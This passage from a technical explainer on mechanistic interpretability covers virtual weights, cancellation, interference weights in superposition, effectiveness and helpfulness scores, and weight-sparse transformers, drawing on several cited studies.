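The most informative remedy is to compute gradients for many inputs and factor them into a few typical cases. For the inputs (3, 1), (5, 2), (1, 3) and (0, 4), the gradients are (1, −1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, 1). The coefficients must be non-negative, because otherwise the single factor (1, −1) could reproduce all four gradients. With this constraint, it takes two factors, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which correspond to the two kinds of boundary. If the sample lacks a rare kind of boundary, the factors will lack it too.

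A simpler precaution is to add up positive and negative routes separately. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* similarly treats positive and negative influences separately, according to one of its notes. In the example, a and b would each have totals of +1 and −1 instead of a single 0. A reader would see two opposing effects, but not when each one occurs.

Cancellation also matters when researchers use expanded weights to decide which neurons to study. Hough, Liu and Ryan (2021) did this in *clip enrichment circuits*, a student project that Voss mentored. They studied the image half of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and ranked neurons by the size of their expanded weights. For a neuron that detects hats, the strongest excitation came from detectors for domes and clothes racks, and the strongest inhibition from detectors for sombreros and boots. They suggested that the hat detector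 may get some of its roundness from the dome detector. A neuron whose effects cancelled, like conv2d2 89, would be near the bottom of such a ranking.

### Virtual weights in transformers

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) applied the same kind of multiplication to transformers, the networks behind modern language models. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Every layer reads this list through one set of weights and adds its output back through another. The running total is called the residual stream.

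Suppose an early neuron adds (2, 0, 1) to the stream for each unit of activation, and a later neuron reads the stream with weights (1, 3, −1). Each unit of activation in the early neuron then adds 2 × 1 + 0 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 1 to the later neuron's input. This is a virtual weight. For whole layers, it is

W(virtual) = W(in, later layer) · W(out, earlier layer)

The stream is a bottleneck, like those in InceptionV1. A single MLP layer, a layer of ordinary neurons that handles one token at a time, typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers together have 100 times as many. The stream's individual dimensions needn't mean anything, because rotating the stream and all the weights connected to it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Multiplying through the stream avoids having to interpret individual dimensions.

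Without normalization, virtual weights exactly describe the direct route between two layers, however far apart they are, because each layer only adds its output to the residual stream. But they don't include routes through the layers in between. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads erase information by writing its negative into the stream. The virtual weight between two layers could therefore be large even though a layer between them removes most of the signal.

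### Normalization and attention

Most transformers normalize the residual stream each time a layer reads it. Layer normalization subtracts the average of the numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. The neighbouring weights and biases can absorb everything except the division. The divisor depends on the input, but it is the same for every route into that layer at that token. Virtual weights of 4 and −2 become 2 and −1 if the divisor is 2, or 1 and −0.5 if it is 4. Their ratio stays the same, but comparing routes that pass through different normalizations is harder.

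Attention layers copy information between tokens. Each layer contains several attention heads, which calculate how much each token should draw from the tokens before it. These amounts are called the attention pattern, and they depend non-linearly on the text. Fixed weights alone determine what a head copies and how it writes that information. If a researcher records the pattern for one text and holds it constant, the head becomes linear. For example, if the product of the fixed weights along a route through the head is 5 and the head's attention to the source token is 0.8, the route contributes 4 for each unit of activation.

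Elhage and colleagues compare this with convolution. A convolutional network has one set of weights for each spatial offset, while a transformer has one for each attention head. A head that always attends to the previous token works exactly like a convolution with an offset of one token.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (Elhage et al., 2021) multiplied the weights all the way from input tokens to predicted tokens in a model with one attention layer and no MLP layers. Each resulting connection linked pieces of text, so it could be understood without pictures. The products also revealed a kind of error. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The head computes where to attend separately from what it predicts, so it can't represent a pattern that depends on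 all three words together.

Holding the attention pattern constant hides how the head computes it. Induction heads, for instance, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. To do this, they rely on a head in an earlier layer that passes each token's identity to the next position. That earlier head matters because it affects where the induction head attends, and fixing the pattern removes this effect.

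### The remaining non-linearity

MLP layers are the hardest to follow connections through because their neurons apply a non-linear function called GeLU, a smoother relative of ReLU. Multiplying weights through them therefore causes the same problems as in InceptionV1. Elhage and colleagues recommend stopping at these neurons and working out what each one represents. Virtual weights can still show which tokens excite a neuron and, in the last MLP layer, which predictions it makes more likely. But the group had little success finding MLP neurons they could interpret.

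Later researchers replaced the MLP layers with components that are easier to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network trained to approximate the MLP outputs with a large set of features. If the attention patterns and normalization divisors are held constant, the direct effects between features are linear for a given input, so the contribution along each route is well defined. However, these contributions are specific to that input, and they describe a replacement model that only approximates the original.

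*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) aims for weights that apply to every input. It studies a one-layer transformer with no normalization, so each route is a fixed product of matrices, and it replaces the MLP with a transcoder plus an error term. Writing out every virtual weight increases the number of parameters from 2.9 million to about 331 million. The direct route from 5,120 token and position inputs to 4,096 possible predictions accounts for about 21 million of these. Some of the resulting weights are interference from superposition.

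Another option is to build the network without the troublesome non-linearity. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2025) studies layers that multiply two linear functions of the input together, and reports competitive performance. The weights of such a layer form an array with three dimensions, which gives the effect of each pair of inputs on each output. A bilinear layer could detect boundaries by computing

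(a − b)² = a² − 2ab + b²

This is large when either side has more detail, and its coefficients of 1, −2 and 1 don't cancel, so a reader could find the boundary detector in the weights. But this only helps with models that people build this way. Reading the weights also gets harder with depth, because two bilinear layers in a row already involve products of four inputs.

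## Which connections matter, and how later work tested this

*Visualizing Weights* deals with the number of connections by focusing on a chosen neuron's largest weights. This leaves a long tail of small weights that at some point become impractical to examine. Voss and her co-authors didn't know how much the tail contributes, but they thought it might hide "a very important and subtle story" because of polysemantic neurons.

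For example, suppose a feature raises the activation of 25 neurons by 0.2 each, and each connects to a later neuron with a weight of 0.2. Together they add 25 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1. Another neuron with an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.5 adds only half as much, but it would be at the top of the list, above the other 25.

The rule can also fail in the opposite way, because a large weight may do nothing useful. Most later research concerns this problem.

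### Interference weights

In superposition, features have to share dimensions. Three features in two dimensions, for example, can't all have perpendicular directions, so the best a network can do is to space them evenly:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87)

A later neuron that needs only the first feature can read the layer with weights (1, 0). Its effective weights from the three features are then 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The second and third features appear to inhibit the neuron, although the task doesn't require this inhibition. The two negative weights are interference weights, and they appear even if a researcher has identified all three features correctly. They do little damage when the features rarely occur together. If the second feature occurs alone, for example, the neuron's sum is −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0.

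Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied the problem in a network for which they knew the right answer. The network computes

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where W squeezes 100 features into 20 dimensions and Wᵀ expands them again. Its task is to return every feature unchanged. Ideally, WᵀW would contain 100 useful weights, one from each feature to itself, and 9,900 zeros. With only 20 dimensions, the network can't produce all those zeros. When Olah and his co-authors trained a second copy from a different random start, the useful weights were again clearly positive, but the interference weights bore no relation to those in the first copy.

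Size separates the two kinds of weight fairly well in this network, but not always in real networks. An earlier study of a language model found a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, whose apparently real and interfering weights overlap in size. Olah and colleagues reproduced the overlap with a harder task, in which the network had to imitate a random pattern of connections among 128 features using 16 dimensions. They couldn't find a version that kept all the properties they wanted after training converged, and they describe the note as very preliminary.

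They also write that they studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference weights. Attribution graphs are the diagrams in *Circuit Tracing* that show how features contribute to one another on a single prompt. A feature that doesn't fire on the prompt contributes nothing, so its interference weights don't appear in the graph. However, each graph covers only one prompt.

### Two measures of a weight

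Turner and two other colleagues then looked for interference in a trained language model. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, they used two methods to score the 331 million virtual weights of the one-layer transformer described earlier.

A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities. For a weight w that leads directly to a possible next token, it is approximately

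effectiveness = ½ · w² · average of [s² · p(1 − p)]

where s is the activation of the weight's source and p is the probability that the model gives the token. Suppose s is always 1. A weight of 4 towards a token with a probability of 0.00001 has an effectiveness of about 0.00008. A weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.08, which is 1,000 times as much.

A weight's helpfulness is the average amount by which the model's loss rises when someone removes the weight. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the actual next token, in units called nats. For the same kind of weight,

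helpfulness = average of [log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + c]

where c is sw if the token really does come next and 0 if it doesn't. For a positive weight, the logarithm is negative, because removing the weight frees probability for other tokens. The term c is the cost of removing support for a correct prediction. If the average is below zero, the weight is harmful.

### Large weights that harm, and large weights that help

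When completing the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the transformer correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to a prediction favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. For this weight, c is therefore always 0 and the average can only be negative, which means the weight only makes predictions on this data worse.

It does very little harm, though, because other routes through the model keep the probability of "utions" low. The weight's effectiveness is therefore only about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and his co-authors sorted by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second. The direct route, the attention layer and the MLP each give their highest score to some wrong token, but all three score "E" fairly highly, so the model gets the word right when it adds their scores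 together.

In other cases the largest weights are the right ones to read. For example, one feature responds to Chinese text. Its largest positive weights favour the East Asian full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and its strongest negative weights suppress Latin-alphabet tokens. These weights are very helpful, and sorting by effectiveness barely changes the list.

Another feature responds mainly to the ends of French and other European words, but its largest weights are for tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves those weights down the list but leaves some of the most harmful weights mixed in with the helpful ones.

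A feature that fires strongly only at line breaks in computer code is harder to read. It depends mainly on evidence of code, which attention brings in about equally at line breaks and at other white space, and on strong negative weights from the other white-space tokens, which stop it from firing there. The weight from the line break itself is weak and positive. The feature's largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but position also reaches it through the attention layer, and the two inputs almost cancel, much as opposite routes did for InceptionV1's boundary detector. Looking only at the largest positive weights would therefore wrongly suggest that position determines when the feature fires.

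To see whether such cases were typical, Turner and his co-authors sampled 1,111 weights from across the model. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, but effectiveness separated them more clearly. The least effective weights made almost no difference, those in the middle were a mixture, and the most effective were all helpful. On every type of route, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

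### How many weights the model needs

The researchers then removed weights from the expanded model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text:

| Share removed | Weights left | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

For comparison, the intact model has a loss of 3.38 nats, and guessing uniformly among all tokens would give 8.32. So most of the virtual weights are dispensable, but choosing which ones to remove by size gave worse results at every level.

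Even so, 50 million weights is about 17 times the original model's parameter count. When the researchers kept only 1% of the weights, close to the original count, performance suffered badly. In a separate random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. The researchers estimated that just 2.4% of the weights, or about 8 million, account for 90% of the total helpfulness. That estimate considers each weight separately, so removing many at once could have a different effect.

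They suspect the remaining difficulty comes from the units, and that the same model might need far fewer connections if someone described it with better features. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody has found such a description of this model.

### What the weights leave out

Both measures need data. The researchers calculated effectiveness over about 537 million tokens of text, and they needed a billion tokens for each sampled weight to establish whether it helped or harmed. The weight from "IN" to "utions" doesn't show that the two never occur together, because that is a fact about the text. If "understanding the weights" includes knowing which of them matter, it requires data as well as the weights.

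The percentages themselves don't carry over to InceptionV1. Training never adjusts virtual weights individually, because each one comes from multiplying matrices through a residual stream of only 256 dimensions. The weights between adjacent layers of InceptionV1 are ordinary parameters, so training can push a harmful one towards zero. Interference is more likely in InceptionV1 when researchers multiply weights through a bottleneck or study features spread over several neurons.

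Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, describes superposition as apparently prevalent in the later layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. He traced a circuit of learned features from animals facing left or right, through animal faces, to dogs' legs and fluffy white fur. He didn't measure how much of the connectivity was interference, so there is no figure for InceptionV1 to compare with the transformer's.

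### Training networks with few weights

Voss and her co-authors hoped that sparse networks, in which most weights are zero, would make the long tail less of a problem. They said it was speculative whether conclusions from such networks would apply to ordinary ones.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models of this kind on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. This applies the article's rule during training, when the network can still adapt to losing its small weights.

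They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines which mark closes it. The circuit's main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a researcher could plausibly find these nine without knowing the task.

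A circuit for counting nested brackets was less tidy, with 283 connections around its main parts, but Gao and colleagues used it to predict a mistake. The circuit estimates depth by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text, so they expected a very long list to dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

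For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Making the model larger improves both, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones.

In *The Difference Between Activation Sparsity, Circuit Sparsity, and Weight Sparsity*, Gao describes weight sparsity as a straightforward way to be sure that a model has no interference weights. Gao is more cautious about superposition in general, and reports that in the circuits for harder tasks, concepts still span several nodes that also have other functions.

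A more serious objection is that the extracted circuits may not reflect the model's true computations. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicated the main results but found evidence of this problem. A small circuit can give the right answers when everything else is frozen but work differently from the intact model. The 16-fold reduction is therefore good evidence that small circuits can do these tasks, but weaker evidence that the models use them.

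To study ordinary networks, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second experiment worked less well. These are two hand-picked examples, so the article's question remains mostly unanswered.

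### Explaining one weight at a time

If sparse training produces cleaner connections, we should be able to explain a surviving weight without first choosing a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this automatically in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They removed one weight and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short rules describing those places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

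To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. This had to recover at least 75% of the weight's effect, while restoring it everywhere else could recover at most 25%. A rule that applied to more than half of the text didn't count. The table gives the share of sampled non-zero weights that passed on one new piece of text, and the share that passed reliably across ten:

| Model | One new text | Ten new texts |
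|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative because they share an architecture. Sparse training made reliable explanations about six times as common, but more than 80% of the remaining weights in both sparse models still failed the strict test.

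The test itself may have caused some of those failures. The rules could refer only to nearby tokens, and one weight in the string-closing circuit passed only when its rule could refer to earlier tokens. The choice of language model also changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same. Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters and doesn't explain what the weight computes.

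### Weights between learned features

Other researchers keep ordinary networks and read the weights between learned features instead of neurons. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) introduces WeightLens, a method that considers only weights that stand out from the rest by several standard deviations. It uses them to list tokens that should activate a feature, then runs each token through the model and keeps the ones that activate it. This gave checked descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. The descriptions were about as good as, or better than, those that other methods derive from large sets of activations. But WeightLens can't describe features that depend on context, which were especially common in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama.

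Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, applied a similar idea to vision transformers, which process images as sequences of patches. They found that raw weights could be large between features that rarely fire together, so they multiplied each weight by how often both features fire:

adjusted weight = (share of cases in which both fire) × (raw weight)

They then disabled the top ten features for each of 50 image classes, ranking the features in three ways. In CLIP, accuracy fell from 60% to 22% when they ranked features by adjusted weight, to 48% when they used raw weight, and to 50% when they used joint firing alone. Two other models showed the same order with smaller differences. The weights therefore contain information that joint firing lacks, but a reader needs both to find the connections that matter most.

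Learned features may not always be the better unit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al.) reports that circuits of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits of sparse autoencoder features.

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weight matrices into simple components. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) used it to divide a 67-million-parameter model into about 10,000 active components, of which the model needs about 205 for each token. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tried the method on one matrix from each of two larger models, and the components were barely more coherent than chance. They got better results by tying each component to a feature in the activations, and they argue that the weights alone allow too many different decompositions.
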